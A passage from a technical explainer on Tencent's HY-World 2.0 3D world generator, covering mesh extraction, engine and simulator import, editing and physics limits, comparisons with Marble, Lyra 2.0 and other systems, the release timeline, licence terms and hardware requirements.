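|---|---|---|---|
| 3.95 m | +5 cm | +9 cm | +7 cm |
| 4.00 m | 0 cm | +4 cm | +2 cm |
| 4.05 m | −5 cm | −1 cm | −3 cm |
| 4.10 m | −10 cm | −6 cm | −8 cm |

The average changes sign two fifths of the way from 4.00 to 4.05 metres, so the wall in the mesh stands at 4.02 metres, halfway between the two estimates. "Truncated" means that the program ignores voxels far behind the surface, because an image of the wall doesn't show whether the space behind it is solid or another room.

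The marching cubes algorithm turns the grid into triangles. It goes through the grid one small cube at a time, with a voxel at each of the eight corners. Each corner is either in front of the surface or behind it, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. The algorithm looks up the pattern's triangles in a table and places the triangles' corners where the distance crosses zero. The program then deletes small disconnected pieces, which removes many of the remaining floaters. It also merges triangles to make the file smaller.

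The mesh loses some detail that the Gaussians could show. If the gaps in the chair's woven seat are smaller than a voxel, they close up or the seat comes out ragged. Deleting small loose pieces can also delete real objects, such as a lamp left disconnected because its cord was too thin to appear in the mesh.

Transparency disappears as well, because each point of a mesh is either surface or empty space. Suppose a thin curtain with opacity 0.6 hangs 2 metres from the camera and 2 metres in front of a wall. If the program blends depth in the same way as colour, the curtain's depth comes out as 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 4 = 2.8 metres, which is in the empty space between the curtain and the wall.

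The HY-World team labels its example meshes "coarse" and doesn't measure their accuracy. In its interactive scenes, the mesh handles collisions and the Gaussians produce the image, so a ragged seat in the mesh doesn't affect how the scene looks. It matters more if the mesh is used alone. The chair and floor also form a single surface, whereas in HunyuanWorld 1.0 the chair would be a separate object.

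## Taking the scene into game engines and robot simulators

To send a character through the room with the red chair, a developer needs the Gaussians to display the room and the mesh to handle collisions. According to the *HY-World 2.0* model card, both import directly into the game engines Unity and Unreal Engine, the 3D modelling program Blender, and Nvidia's robot simulator Isaac Sim. All four support ordinary meshes, but Gaussians usually need extra software.

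### Which files load where

WorldMirror 2.0 saves its reconstruction of a real room as a folder of files. Tencent's *HunyuanWorld 2.0* documentation lists the Gaussians and the point cloud as two PLY files, along with depth maps, normal maps and camera data, but no mesh. For generated worlds, none of the five scripts in the model card has a mesh as its stated output, so a developer may have to make one with other software.

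The program creates one Gaussian per pixel, so thirty copies of the example photograph would produce about 18 million Gaussians at the default size. It then merges neighbouring Gaussians and by default keeps at most 5 million. Each is stored as 14 numbers, so 5 million take up about 280 megabytes. The program also removes the sky, so an outdoor reconstruction needs a sky from the game engine.

A PLY file can store points with any set of properties, so an importer that doesn't support a Gaussian's properties may show only dots.

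| Program | Mesh | Gaussians | Top edge of the chair's back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | Loads directly as OBJ or FBX | Add-on | (1, −0.5, 4) |
| Unreal Engine | Loads directly as OBJ or FBX | Third-party plug-in | (400, 100, −50) |
| Blender | Loads directly as OBJ or PLY | Add-on | (1, 4, −0.5) |
| Isaac Sim | Needs conversion to USD, its scene format | Need conversion too | (4, −1, −0.5) |

Unity has the best-documented options. Aras Pranckevičius's plug-in imports finished PLY files for editing and rendering, according to Radiance Fields' *Streamed Reality Generates Gaussian Splats Inside the Unity Editor*. Radiance Fields' *SplatBridge Brings Streamed Gaussian Splats and Splat Colliders to Unity 6* reports that SplatBridge, a newer add-on, costs $24.99 and runs on Windows, macOS and Android but not in web browsers. SplatBridge can also turn Gaussians into a MeshCollider, the Unity component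 that detects collisions with a mesh, according to the news column in Radiance Fields' *Esri Adds Georeferenced Gaussian Splat Layers to the ArcGIS Maps SDK*. This conversion would help a developer who has only Tencent's Gaussians.

Users in the forum thread *Official Support for Gaussian Splat rendering* ask Epic, the maker of Unreal Engine, to add built-in support for Gaussian splats. One user points to a plug-in from the makers of the Postshot software and believes it works with Unreal Engine 5.4 and later. Epic may have added its own support since.

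A "directly importable" scene can still need some conversion, as the last column of the table shows. In WorldMirror 2.0's coordinates, the chair's edge is 1 metre right, 0.5 metres down and 4 metres forward. The importer has to convert these coordinates because each program arranges its axes differently and Unreal Engine uses centimetres. It also has to adjust the rotation of every Gaussian. If it flips the vertical axis of their positions but leaves their rotations unchanged, flat Gaussians on a roof that slopes towards the camera at 45 degrees end up at right angles to the roof.

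The developer may also have to correct the size and tilt of a reconstructed room. If a real door is 2 metres high but measures 0.8 units in the file, the whole scene has to be scaled up by a factor of 2.5. WorldMirror 2.0 expresses any camera poses the user supplies relative to the first photograph's camera. If that camera pointed 10 degrees downwards, the floor will probably slope by 10 degrees in the imported scene, and a ball would roll across it.

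### A picture and an invisible mesh

With both files in place, a typical engine handles each frame like this:

1. The player presses a key, and the physics code checks whether the character would run into the mesh. It usually treats the character as a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends.
2. If there is a wall in the way, the code removes the part of the movement that points into it: v′ = v − (v · n)n, where v is the movement and n is the wall's surface normal. A character who walks north-east into a wall on the east side has v = (1, 1) and n = (−1, 0). The result is v′ = (0, 1), so the character slides north along the wall.
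3. The engine draws the character and records its distance from the camera at each pixel.
4. The splat renderer draws the Gaussians in front of the character and skips those behind. Through a curtain with opacity 0.6, the pixel is 60% curtain and 40% character.

The player never sees the mesh, but notices when it doesn't match the picture. If the mesh wall is 5 centimetres in front of the visible one, the character stops short, and if it is 5 centimetres behind, the character's shoulder sinks into the wall. A hole in the mesh floor is worse, because the character falls through ground that looks solid.

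Tencent simplifies the meshes so that scenes load quickly, which *HY-World 2.0* describes as a balance between physical plausibility and efficiency. The paper's example images show characters on stairs and inside buildings. If simplification turned the stairs into a ramp, it would do little harm in a game, but a walking robot would be training on the wrong shape.

### WorldLens, Tencent's renderer

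Tencent's own software for this job is called WorldLens. *HY-World 2.0* mentions it in the abstract and conclusion but doesn't explain how it works. The listed features are an architecture that isn't tied to one engine, automatic lighting, collision detection, support for characters, and "training-rendering co-design". The last phrase probably means that the team trains the Gaussians so that they can be drawn quickly. Using plain colours and removing redundant Gaussians would both fit that description.

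The lighting is image-based, which means that a picture of the surroundings serves as the light source. In the standard method, the brightness of a matt surface is

(ρ/π) · Σ L(d) · max(0, n · d) · Δω

Here ρ is the share of light the surface reflects, n is the surface normal, and L(d) is the brightness of the picture in direction d. The sum runs over all pixels, and Δω is the area each pixel covers on a sphere of radius 1 around the character.

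Suppose the room has a brightness of 1 in every direction, except for a window with a brightness of 10 that covers 0.2 of the full sphere's 12.57 steradians. A character's skin reflects half the light. The cheek facing away from the window has a brightness of 0.5, and the cheek facing it has a brightness of 0.5 · (1 + 9 · 0.2/π) = 0.79. This difference makes the character seem to stand in the same light as the room.

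HY-Pano 2.0's panorama would be an obvious light source, although the team doesn't say whether WorldLens uses it. An ordinary image file caps brightness, so it may store a window and a sheet of white paper as the same white. The renderer would have to estimate how much brighter the window is.

WorldLens is missing from the list of released components in the model card, and also from the Chinese version of the *HY-World 2.0* card. Users can try first-person and third-person exploration on Tencent's product page, which probably runs on WorldLens. At launch they had to apply for access, according to 李 (2026), in *腾讯发布并开源混元世界模型 2.0 可一键生成3D空间*. Developers who generate scenes on their own machines need a different renderer. (The driving benchmark that Liang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *WorldLens*, present is unrelated.)

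### Moving a chair that isn't a separate object

The model card describes the output as "fully editable". A developer can indeed select, move, recolour or delete any Gaussian, but the pipeline doesn't separate them into objects. Moving the red chair half a metre to the left takes several steps:

1. Select the chair's Gaussians by hand, including those at the legs that blend into the floor.
2. Move them, and fill any holes in the floor where the legs stood.
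3. Cut the chair out of the mesh and move it by the same distance. Otherwise, characters walk through the visible chair and bump into an invisible one.
4. Repaint the floor, because the chair's shadow has stayed behind.

The separate layers of HunyuanWorld 1.0 avoided most of this work.

The shadow stays because the light is part of the stored colours. If the floor reflects 60% of the light and the chair's shadow halves the light that reaches it, the file stores 0.6 for the sunny floor and 0.3 for the shaded floor. Nothing in the file distinguishes the shaded patch from a darker carpet. If the developer adds a lamp that doubles the stored brightness everywhere, the shaded patch becomes 0.6 and the rest becomes 1.2, so the old shadow remains even if the lamp shines straight at it.

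For the same reason, a lamp in the scene can't be switched off. None of the 14 numbers stored for each Gaussian describes how rough or metallic a surface is. The model card also lists "accurate lighting". That may be true of a character that WorldLens lights, but the exported room has only the lighting it was generated with.

Other software covers some of the editing. SplatBridge 1.0.4 has no editing tools, and its developer, Stray Cats, refers users to SuperSplat. Radiance Fields' *Gaussian Splatting Unity Plugin gets an update* lists Splat Rig, a Blender add-on from December 2026 that bends Gaussians with a digital skeleton. The user takes a simple stand-in mesh and marks which parts each bone moves, and the add-on saves the poses as a series of PLY files. An artist could use this to animate a curtain, but the curtain wouldn't react when a character touched it.

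### What a robot can practise

The scenes are static, so the engine has to do any simulation, despite the word "simulating" in the full title of *HY-World 2.0*. A door has no hinge and usually no gap between it and its frame, and a cup on a table is a bump in the table's surface.

To make the chair movable, a developer has to cut it out as described above and then give it a collision shape. If Unity's physics will move the object, a mesh used as its collision shape has to be convex, meaning without dents. One convex shape around the whole chair would fill the space under the seat, so the developer builds the collision shape from several convex pieces, such as the seat, the back and the legs.

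The chair also needs a mass and a friction value, which the files don't include. If it weighs 6 kilograms and has a friction coefficient of 0.4, it starts to slide at 0.4 · 6 · 9.8 = 23.5 newtons. With a coefficient of 0.3, it slides at 17.6 newtons. A robot that pushes with 20 newtons would learn that the chair moves in the second case but not in the first.

| Task | Possible in the exported scene? |
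|---|---|
| Driving around the chair | Yes, if the mesh matches the picture |
| Recognizing the chair with a camera | Yes, but the developer has to label the chair |
| Climbing stairs | Only if the mesh preserves the steps |
| Pushing the chair | Only after the developer separates it and sets its physics |
| Opening a door | Only after the developer cuts it out and adds a hinge |

Navigation is therefore the most suitable use. The simulator renders the robot's camera view from the Gaussians and uses the mesh for its wheels and distance sensors. Robotics researchers already combine Gaussians with physics engines in this way, and Nvidia's Lyra 2.0 can export scenes to Isaac Sim. However, small errors matter more in robot simulation than in games. A 3-centimetre bump in the mesh could stop a small simulated cleaning robot where the real floor is flat.

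### Generating objects instead of scenes

Tencent has a separate line of models for single objects. When it announced the global launch of its Hunyuan 3D Engine, Tencent distinguished Hunyuan 3D 3.0, which makes high-quality objects, from its world models, which make large environments to explore. The object platform exports OBJ and GLB, two common mesh formats.

The newest object model, Hy3D 3.6, came out on 27 November 2026. According to TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy3D 3.6 for professional 3D asset generation* (2026), it learns shape, texture and material properties together and is particularly suited to characters, creatures, clothing and complex props. It also produces material maps, which are images that typically record a surface's own colour, roughness and metallic shine separately. An engine can use these maps to calculate how the chair looks under a new lamp, which it can't do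 with HY-World 2.0's stored colours.

Other Tencent models prepare objects for use in games. Scenario's *Hunyuan 3D Models* describes Polygen 1.5, which rebuilds a dense mesh with tidy four-sided faces, and Hunyuan 3D Part, which splits a mesh into its components. A developer could generate a room with HY-World 2.0, then replace a chair in it with one from Hy3D 3.6. The developer would still need to give the new chair a mass and a friction value.

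Hyper3D WorldGen, from September 2026, builds the whole scene from separate objects. A chair is much easier to move because it has its own mesh. But the system has to get every object's size and position right, or a cup may hover above the table. In HY-World 2.0, the cup and the table come from the same images, so they normally touch, but they are also stuck together.

### Use in games and films

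Tencent promotes HY-World 2.0 for building game maps, testing early level designs and preparing assets. It could use the system in its own games, since it owns the studios behind titles such as *Honor of Kings*. But Lin notes in *Tencent’s HY-World 2.0 moves AI beyond video into editable 3D worlds* that Tencent didn't disclose at launch whether any specific game was using it. Early level design suits the system well because designers can walk through a layout before artists replace the parts that players will handle.

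Tencent's object models have clearer links to production. TechNode reports that the company has built Hy3D 3.6 into its game-asset platform, LAP, and its filmmaking platform, WorkRally. Tencent says that more than 150 enterprises in mainland China, including Unity China, have integrated its Hunyuan 3D model. That figure doesn't show how many of them, if any, use HY-World 2.0.

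## How good the finished worlds are

HY-World 2.0 needs about 12 minutes to turn a text or a photograph into a finished world. The technical report, *HY-World 2.0*, breaks the time down by stage:

| Stage | Time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Panorama | 15 s | 2% |
| Camera paths | 182 s | 26% |
| New views | 286 s | 40% |
| Reconstruction and alignment | 102 s | 14% |
| Gaussians | 127 s | 18% |
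| Total | 712 s | 100% |

The team calls this 10 minutes, although 712 seconds is nearly 12 minutes. It measured the times on Nvidia H20 processors, but neither its runtime analysis nor the *HY-World 2.0* model card gives the number of processors for world generation.

Eight H20s is a reasonable guess, because the first WorldStereo needed 9 seconds per clip on eight of them after distillation. At that speed, 286 seconds is enough for about 32 clips, close to WorldNav's maximum of 35 paths. If all eight were busy the whole time, one world would take 95 minutes of processor time, so someone with a single H20 would probably wait much longer than 12 minutes. The speed also depends on shortcuts, such as storing some numbers with 8 bits and reusing results between denoising steps.

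### Marble, the closed competitor

Tencent compares its finished worlds with those from Marble, a closed product from World Labs. Marble generates 3D scenes from text, images or video, and exports them as Gaussians or meshes. World Labs (2025) opened it to everyone on 12 November 2025.

Marble has changed since Tencent tested it. World Labs' *Release notes* (2026) list two new models, Marble 1.1 and 1.1 Plus, on 2 April. On 1 September the company announced a successor, Atlas, which was trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data and will power future versions of Marble, according to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026). Atlas also produces Gaussians, according to Rubloff's *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*. World Labs announced on 28 September that it was joining the chipmaker AMD, and released Atlas on 12 November, according to the posts listed in its *Research & Insights*.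 The company's home page now presents Atlas as its latest model, next to a showcase of projects built with Marble.

The HY-World team compared HY-World 2.0 with Marble 1.0 as of 30 March 2026, three days before Marble 1.1 came out. In one comparison, both systems received the same panorama, so only the stages after panorama generation affected the results. In the other, both received the same ordinary image and generated their own panoramas.

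In both cases, the team chose example views and judged them by eye, with no overall score or user study. The team found that Marble often departed from the input, even in areas the input clearly showed. Marble's scenes also became blurry or had parts missing when the camera moved far from its starting point. HY-World's scenes had fewer of these problems on fences, cars, furniture, mountains and arcade machines.

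The claim about fidelity to the input is the most believable. HY-World trains its Gaussians on views cut from the panorama, so the finished scene should look much like the panorama when seen from its centre. The team could have measured this by rendering both systems' scenes from the centre and using PSNR to compare each render with the shared panorama.

The broader claim, that the results are "comparable" to Marble's, has less support. The examples show that HY-World 2.0 can match or beat Marble 1.0 on some scenes, but not how often it does. If it won on only 30% of scenes, a team that tried 40 would still have 12 wins to publish. A blind test on randomly chosen inputs would be much stronger evidence. For example, if users preferred HY-World's version of 60 scenes out of 100, the true rate at which they prefer it would probably be between 50% and 70%. Results against Marble 1.0 wouldn't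 apply to Marble 1.1 or Atlas, which the team didn't test.

### Tests by other teams

Amap, Alibaba's mapping service, published scores for complete scenes in July. AMAP CV Lab's *ABot-3DWorld 0* (2026) presents a competing system. Like HY-World 2.0, it starts with a panorama and ends with Gaussians, but it generates panoramic video instead of keyframes and uses an image model to repair flaws in the finished scene.

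The Amap team ran both systems on the same inputs with default settings and rendered a fixed set of new views from each scene. It scored the views on four measures, all of which are better when higher. Three measure image quality, including Laion-Aes, which predicts how attractive people would find an image. The fourth, CLIP-I, compares the views with the input.

| Measure | Indoor: HY-World 2.0 | Indoor: ABot | Outdoor: HY-World 2.0 | Outdoor: ABot | All: HY-World 2.0 | All: ABot |
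|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Align | **4.158** | 4.150 | **3.759** | 3.696 | **4.076** | 4.043 |
| CLIP-IQA+ | 0.541 | **0.557** | **0.522** | 0.520 | 0.535 | **0.547** |
| Laion-Aes | 5.328 | **5.505** | 5.189 | **5.367** | 5.314 | **5.490** |
| CLIP-I | 0.913 | **0.919** | 0.897 | **0.906** | 0.911 | **0.917** |

HY-World 2.0 and ABot have similar scores. ABot's clearest lead is about 3%, on Laion-Aes, and HY-World 2.0 is slightly ahead on Q-Align. All four measures rate single images, so they can't detect contradictions between views.

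The overall scores are also inconsistent with the separate indoor and outdoor scores. For HY-World 2.0, the overall CLIP-IQA+ score implies that 67% of the test was indoors, but the overall Laion-Aes score implies 90%. The full set may include scenes that belong to neither group, or some of the averages may be wrong.

The Amap team says it followed the procedure in Tencent's section on complete worlds, but that section contains no image scores. The team compared its scenes with Marble's only by eye, so its test doesn't rank Marble against HY-World 2.0 either.

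*Valerant*, from September, reports a much larger gap in favour of its own system. HY-World 2.0 got 16.67% of the preferences in the user study mentioned earlier and 20% from an AI judge. These figures are one sixth and one fifth, which a small number of votes could easily produce, so I would treat the size of the gap with caution.

Valerant has an advantage in exploration because it can react to what it discovers on the way, unlike WorldNav, which plans every path in advance. At each step, Valerant generates a short video for each of five possible moves, such as walking forward or turning left. It reconstructs the space in each video, rules out moves that would cause a collision, and picks the one that best combines new coverage with forward progress. A test that scores map size would therefore favour Valerant, even if its individual views were no better.

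### Lyra 2.0: turning a walkthrough into a scene

Nvidia released the weights of Lyra 2.0 on 15 April 2026, a day before HY-World 2.0 came out. *Lyra 2.0* (Shen, Bahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates a long walkthrough video from one image and then converts the video into Gaussians and a mesh. The user draws the camera path one section at a time and can describe in text what should come into view.

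Long videos tend to go wrong in two ways, which Shen and colleagues call spatial forgetting and temporal drifting. In spatial forgetting, the camera returns to a place it left hundreds of frames ago, but those frames are no longer part of the model's input, so the model generates the place from scratch. In temporal drifting, small errors build up from one section to the next until colours shift and walls bend.

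To prevent forgetting, Lyra 2.0 looks up old frames by their geometry:

1. The program estimates a depth map for every frame and stores the resulting points separately. It never merges them into one cloud, because errors in one frame's depth would then affect the others.
2. Before generating a new section, it projects the stored points into the planned view and checks which ones are visible. If a wall is 3 metres away and the chair is behind it at 5 metres, the chair's points don't count. The searches in WorldPlay and WorldStereo 2.0 lack this check.
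3. It picks up to five frames that together cover as much of the new view as possible. Suppose frame A covers 60% of the view, frame B covers 55% but mostly the same part, and frame C covers a different 30%. The program picks A and then C.
4. It gives each pixel of the chosen frames a label and uses the depth map to move the label to the matching place in the new view.

The label is

(u, v, 2j/5 − 1)

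where u and v are the pixel's column and row on a scale from −1 to 1, and j is the frame's number, from 0 to 4. If the example photograph is frame 2, the top edge of the chair's back gets the label (0.42, 0.31, −0.2). The video model can use this to find the matching part of the old frame, but it has to generate the colours itself.

WorldStereo 2.0 receives a rendered image of the coloured points. Shen and colleagues avoided such images because they have holes and stretched edges, which a video model tends to copy. The HY-World team handles this problem by training on deliberately damaged point clouds.

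To reduce drift, Shen and colleagues train the model on its own mistakes. The program mixes noise ε into the latent z of the earlier frames, giving z_t = (1 − t) · z + t · ε, where t is at most 0.5. The model then removes the noise in a single step:

z̃ = z_t − t · v

Here v is the model's prediction of ε − z. If z = 1, ε = 0 and t = 0.4, then z_t = 0.6. The correct v is −1, which restores the original value of 1. If the model predicts −0.9, the result is 0.96. The model then receives this slightly wrong version of the past as input but is still scored against the correct next frames, so it learns to correct errors instead of adding to them.

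Finally, a version of Depth Anything 3 predicts the Gaussians in one pass. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned it on Lyra's output so that it tolerates small inconsistencies between frames.

### How well Lyra 2.0 works

Shen and colleagues tested the finished scenes by rendering new views and comparing them with real photographs. The table shows their results on Tanks-and-Temples, which wasn't part of the training data. For the test, the team rebuilt CaM and SPMem, two video models with memory. FID measures how much two sets of images differ overall. Lower FID and LPIPS scores are better.

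| System | LPIPS | FID | Subjective quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaM + Depth Anything 3 | 0.693 | 94.02 | 9.79 |
| SPMem + Depth Anything 3 | 0.666 | 94.11 | 9.95 |
| Lyra 2.0 + ordinary Depth Anything 3 | 0.648 | 79.36 | 14.42 |
| Lyra 2.0, complete | **0.629** | **72.47** | **18.80** |

Both the better video and the fine-tuned reconstruction model help. But Lyra's video scored 43.35 for subjective quality on the same dataset, more than twice the finished scene's score. The new viewpoints are harder than those in the video, so reconstruction may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge a 3D system by its video alone.

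The methods for reducing forgetting and drift also involve tradeoffs. When Lyra 2.0 was not trained on its own mistakes, its style consistency fell from 85.07 to 77.98 and its camera control from 63.87 to 53.92, but the subjective quality of its video rose to 47.88. Merging all the frames into one point cloud lowered camera control to 49.86. Gen3C, which relies on renderings of the known geometry, scored higher than Lyra 2.0 on camera control (70.91 against 63.87), but its pictures were much worse.

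Neither team compared its finished scenes with the other's. Shen and colleagues tested only Tencent's older WorldPlay, and Tencent tested only the first Lyra. The designs differ at almost every step:

| | HY-World 2.0 | Lyra 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A panorama of the whole room | One image |
| Camera path | WorldNav plans it in advance | The user extends it section by section |
| New views | Separate keyframes | Continuous video |
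| Geometry used as memory | One fixed point cloud | A separate set of points for each frame |
| Gaussians | Optimized for each scene | Predicted in one pass |

HY-World 2.0 fixes the appearance of the whole room at the start, so each clip has a common reference. Lyra 2.0 has to generate the wall behind the camera when the user turns around, but the user can keep going through one door after another. Lyra 2.0's test with a merged point cloud is only weak evidence against Tencent's design, because HY-World 2.0's point cloud doesn't change during generation.

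### Where the scenes break down

*ABot-3DWorld 0* describes the same flaws in HY-World 2.0 and Marble: blind spots where the input shows little, blur on fine structures, and distorted shapes when the viewer moves far from the starting point. The Amap team says its own scenes do better on water, signs and detailed textures. As a competitor, it had reason to choose examples that favour its system, but we would expect these flaws from HY-World 2.0's design.

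Blind spots can occur behind anything that WorldNav's paths don't reach. Blur appears when keyframes are inconsistent and training produces a compromise between them. Water is difficult because reflections can't move with the viewer when each Gaussian has the same colour from every angle.

The Amap team also reports that when Marble receives several photographs or a video of a real place, it seems to discard much of what they show and generates content that isn't in them. Tencent similarly complains that Marble departs from its input, but both teams chose their own examples.

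Lyra 2.0 still drifts somewhat. *L3G-World* (2026), which presents a competing video model, tested it on long paths that end where they began. Lyra's last frame was reasonably close to the first but not fully aligned with it. Misalignment matters more in a 3D scene than in a video, because both frames contribute to the scene. If a chair has shifted by 10 centimetres between them, the reconstruction may contain two overlapping chairs. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a benchmark for long videos, also includes Lyra 2.0 but scores only its video, not the 3D scene.

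## What was released, and what it takes to use it

Tencent published HY-World 2.0 in three steps over 32 days. The dates come from its model card, *HY-World 2.0*:

| Date in 2026 | What Tencent released | What users could then do |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Technical report, part of the code, WorldMirror 2.0 | Reconstruct a real place from photographs or video |
| 11 May | HY-Pano 2.0 | Make a panorama from a text or an image |
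| 18 May | WorldStereo 2.0 and the code for world generation | Turn a panorama into a 3D scene |

The abstract of the April report, *HY-World 2.0*, includes the sentence "We release all model weights, code, and technical details", but at that point this was true only of reconstruction. The April version of the model card was more accurate. In it, Tencent promised to release the other weights and recommended using HunyuanWorld 1.0 and the first WorldStereo in the meantime. The remaining weights arrived within five weeks. As of 22 July, the latest entry in the card's news list was dated 18 May.

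### Open weights, but no way to repeat the training

The code Tencent released is inference code, which runs models that are already trained. Its list of planned and completed releases does not include training code, training data, or the WorldLens renderer.

Someone with the weights can run every stage, inspect it and replace parts of it. But a company that wanted to make WorldStereo 2.0 better at warehouses would have to write its own training code from the report's description and find its own warehouse videos. The only training code Tencent released is for optimizing the Gaussians. The code includes a modified version of gsplat, an open library for drawing and training Gaussians, with the MaskGaussian method built in.

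World generation also depends on models from other companies, such as Qwen3-VL, SAM3 and MoGe-2. Each has its own licence, which a business has to check along with Tencent's terms.

### The licence

HY-World 2.0 has its own licence, tencent-hy-world-2.0-community, in License.txt. *Hunyuan World 2.0 (3D World Model)*, a guide from the GPU-rental marketplace Clore.ai, warns that the licence is neither Apache 2.0 nor MIT, two standard licences that allow almost any use. The guide adds that the commercial terms differ from those of Hunyuan3D 2.1, one of Tencent's models for single objects.

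Tencent's licences for other models vary too much to show what this one permits:

| Model | Excluded places | Companies that need separate permission |
|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan 3D 2.0 (January 2025) | European Union, United Kingdom, South Korea | Those with more than 1 million monthly users |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 (September 2025) | The same three | Those with more than 100 million monthly users |
| Hy3, full version (2026) | None | None |

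The HunyuanImage licence, from Tencent (2025), may be the closest to HY-World 2.0's, since HY-Pano-2 is probably adapted from HunyuanImage. But Tencent can change its terms. The preview of its language model Hy3 had geographical restrictions, which Tencent dropped when it released the full version under Apache 2.0, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*. Users in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea therefore need to check License.txt to find out whether they may use HY-World 2.0.

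The Hunyuan 3D 2.0 licence, also from Tencent (2025), shows which clauses to look for:

- **Territory.** The exclusion covers the model's outputs as well as the model. Under these terms, a Canadian studio that generated a chair for a game could not distribute the chair in Germany.
- **Company size.** The limit of 1 million monthly users applies to all of a company's products together. It refers to the month before the model's release, so a company that grows later doesn't appear to need separate permission.
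- **Outputs.** Tencent claims no rights in what users generate and makes them solely responsible for it.
- **Training other models.** Users may not use the model or its outputs to improve any other AI model, apart from versions derived from Hunyuan 3D 2.0 itself.
- **Forbidden uses.** These include military use and publishing generated content without labelling it as machine-made.

A ban on training other models would matter much more for HY-World 2.0 than for a generator of single objects. Tencent promotes the model's scenes for robot simulation, and a robotics lab that trained a navigation network in a generated room would arguably be using the output to improve another AI model. The lab would need Tencent's permission, while a game studio would be unaffected.

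The usual standard for "open source" is the Open Source Definition of the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that reviews software licences. Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and criterion 6 against fields of endeavour, as summarized in *Submission*, a licence proposal on the organization's mailing list. Tencent's Hunyuan 3D 2.0 licence fails both because it excludes users by location and company size and bans some uses. The ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, accordingly lists it as "source-available", a label for code that people can read but not use freely. HY-World 2.0 would belong in the same category if its License.txt contains any one of these restrictions.

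The Open Source Initiative's 2024 Open Source AI Definition requires the complete code used to train a system and detailed information about its training data. HY-World 2.0 doesn't meet this definition, regardless of its licence, because Tencent hasn't released the training code, so "open weights" describes the release better than "open source".

### What hardware the models need

A model's weights usually take two bytes per parameter. They have to fit in the graphics card's memory along with the images and intermediate results, unless the program keeps some of this data elsewhere. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a powerful consumer card, has 24 gigabytes of memory, and the RTX 5090 has 32.

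| Model | Parameters | Weights at two bytes each | Weights at one byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldMirror 2.0 | 1.2 billion | 2.4 GB | 1.2 GB |
| WorldStereo 2.0 | 17 billion | 34 GB | 17 GB |
| HY-Pano-2 | 80 billion | 160 GB | 80 GB |
| HY-Pano-2-Qwen | 0.425 billion | 0.85 GB, probably plus a full Qwen image model | 0.43 GB, plus the same |

**Reconstruction runs on one consumer graphics card.** The Clore.ai guide recommends at least 16 gigabytes of memory and says 12 to 24 is typical. Most of this is for the photographs, not the model's weights. Tencent measured 15.1 gigabytes for 32 medium-sized images at 16-bit precision, with each extra image adding about 0.28. At that rate, a 24-gigabyte card can handle about 60 images. The thirty photographs of the room with the red chair would need about 14.5 gigabytes, which is a tight fit on a 16-gigabyte card.

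WorldStereo 2.0's weights alone slightly exceed the memory of an RTX 5090, but they fit easily on an 80-gigabyte data-centre card. One common way to run such a model on a smaller card is to store each weight in one byte. This reduces the total to 17 gigabytes, which leaves 7 gigabytes on an RTX 4090 for everything else, but it may reduce picture quality.

The other way is to keep the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and send them to the card a few layers at a time. If the connection carries 25 gigabytes per second, sending all 34 gigabytes takes about 1.4 seconds. The distilled version of WorldStereo 2.0 needs four passes per clip, so 35 clips would require 140 transfers, or a little over three minutes. The calculations would take much longer, about 42 minutes for 35 clips on a single H20 at the speed of the first WorldStereo after distillation. A user with one good card might therefore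 manage this stage, though slowly, but Tencent's instructions don't describe this setup.

**HY-Pano-2 needs a server.** Its weights would fill two 80-gigabyte cards, leaving no memory to run the model. Even at half a byte per parameter, they would take up 40 gigabytes, more than an RTX 5090 holds. HY-Pano-2-Qwen is lighter. If it is an add-on for Alibaba's Qwen-Image, it also needs that model, whose roughly 20 billion parameters take up another 40 gigabytes.

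Users can skip this stage, because the world-generation code starts from a finished panorama. The panorama could come from HunyuanWorld 1.0, as Tencent suggested in April, or probably from a 360-degree camera. The largest model still needed would then be WorldStereo 2.0, unless the user picks a large version of Qwen3-VL to plan the camera paths.

The disk has to hold all the models, but the graphics cards never have to hold them all at once because the stages run one after another. HY-Pano-2, WorldStereo 2.0 and WorldMirror 2.0 take up about 196 gigabytes, not counting the models from other companies. The 80-gigabyte minimum in the Clore.ai guide dates from before the May releases and covers only reconstruction.

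The hardware can also be rented. The guide lists one vendor's spring 2026 prices as about $0.50 to $2 a day for an RTX 4090, $5 to $8 for an 80-gigabyte A100, and $15 to $40 for two to four H100s. At those prices, occasional users probably don't need to buy a server. Displaying a finished scene takes much less computing power. Tencent states in the model card that consumer graphics cards can do it in real time, which is plausible for a file of about 78 megabytes.

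Installation takes some technical skill. Tencent recommends Python 3.11 or later and version 12.8 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics cards. It advises users to get reconstruction working before adding the parts for world generation, which include a path-planning extension that users must build from source code. Running a reconstruction on several processors requires at least as many images as processors.

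### Using it without a graphics card

Tencent also runs HY-World 2.0 on its own 3D website, which required users to apply for access at launch. The Chinese model card, *HY-World 2.0*, describes the service as free to try but warns that it is "Very Crowded Now". The international version of Tencent's 3D platform offers 20 free generations a day, but Tencent announced that allowance in 2025, before HY-World 2.0 existed, so it may not cover whole worlds.

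The user prithivMLmods also hosts an unofficial demo on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A reply linked to it after another user, szykadam, asked there for a way to try the system online, in *HY-World 2.0 demo?*.

### How many people use it

Hugging Face counted 2,241 downloads of HY-World 2.0 in the month before 22 July 2026, two months after Tencent released the last of the weights. On GitHub, where Tencent publishes the code, the project gained 444 stars (a kind of bookmark) and users opened eight issues (bug reports or questions) in the 30 days before 27 May, according to SourcePulse's *HY-World-2.0 by Tencent-Hunyuan*.

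These are small numbers for Tencent. Its Hunyuan 3D models passed 3 million downloads on Hugging Face between November 2024 and some point in 2025, an average of more than 200,000 a month, or nearly a hundred times as many as HY-World 2.0 had in early summer. The comparison is rough because the older figure covers several models, some of them new at the time. Downloads are also a poor measure of users, because one person may download a model many times and a company may download it once for a hundred employees.

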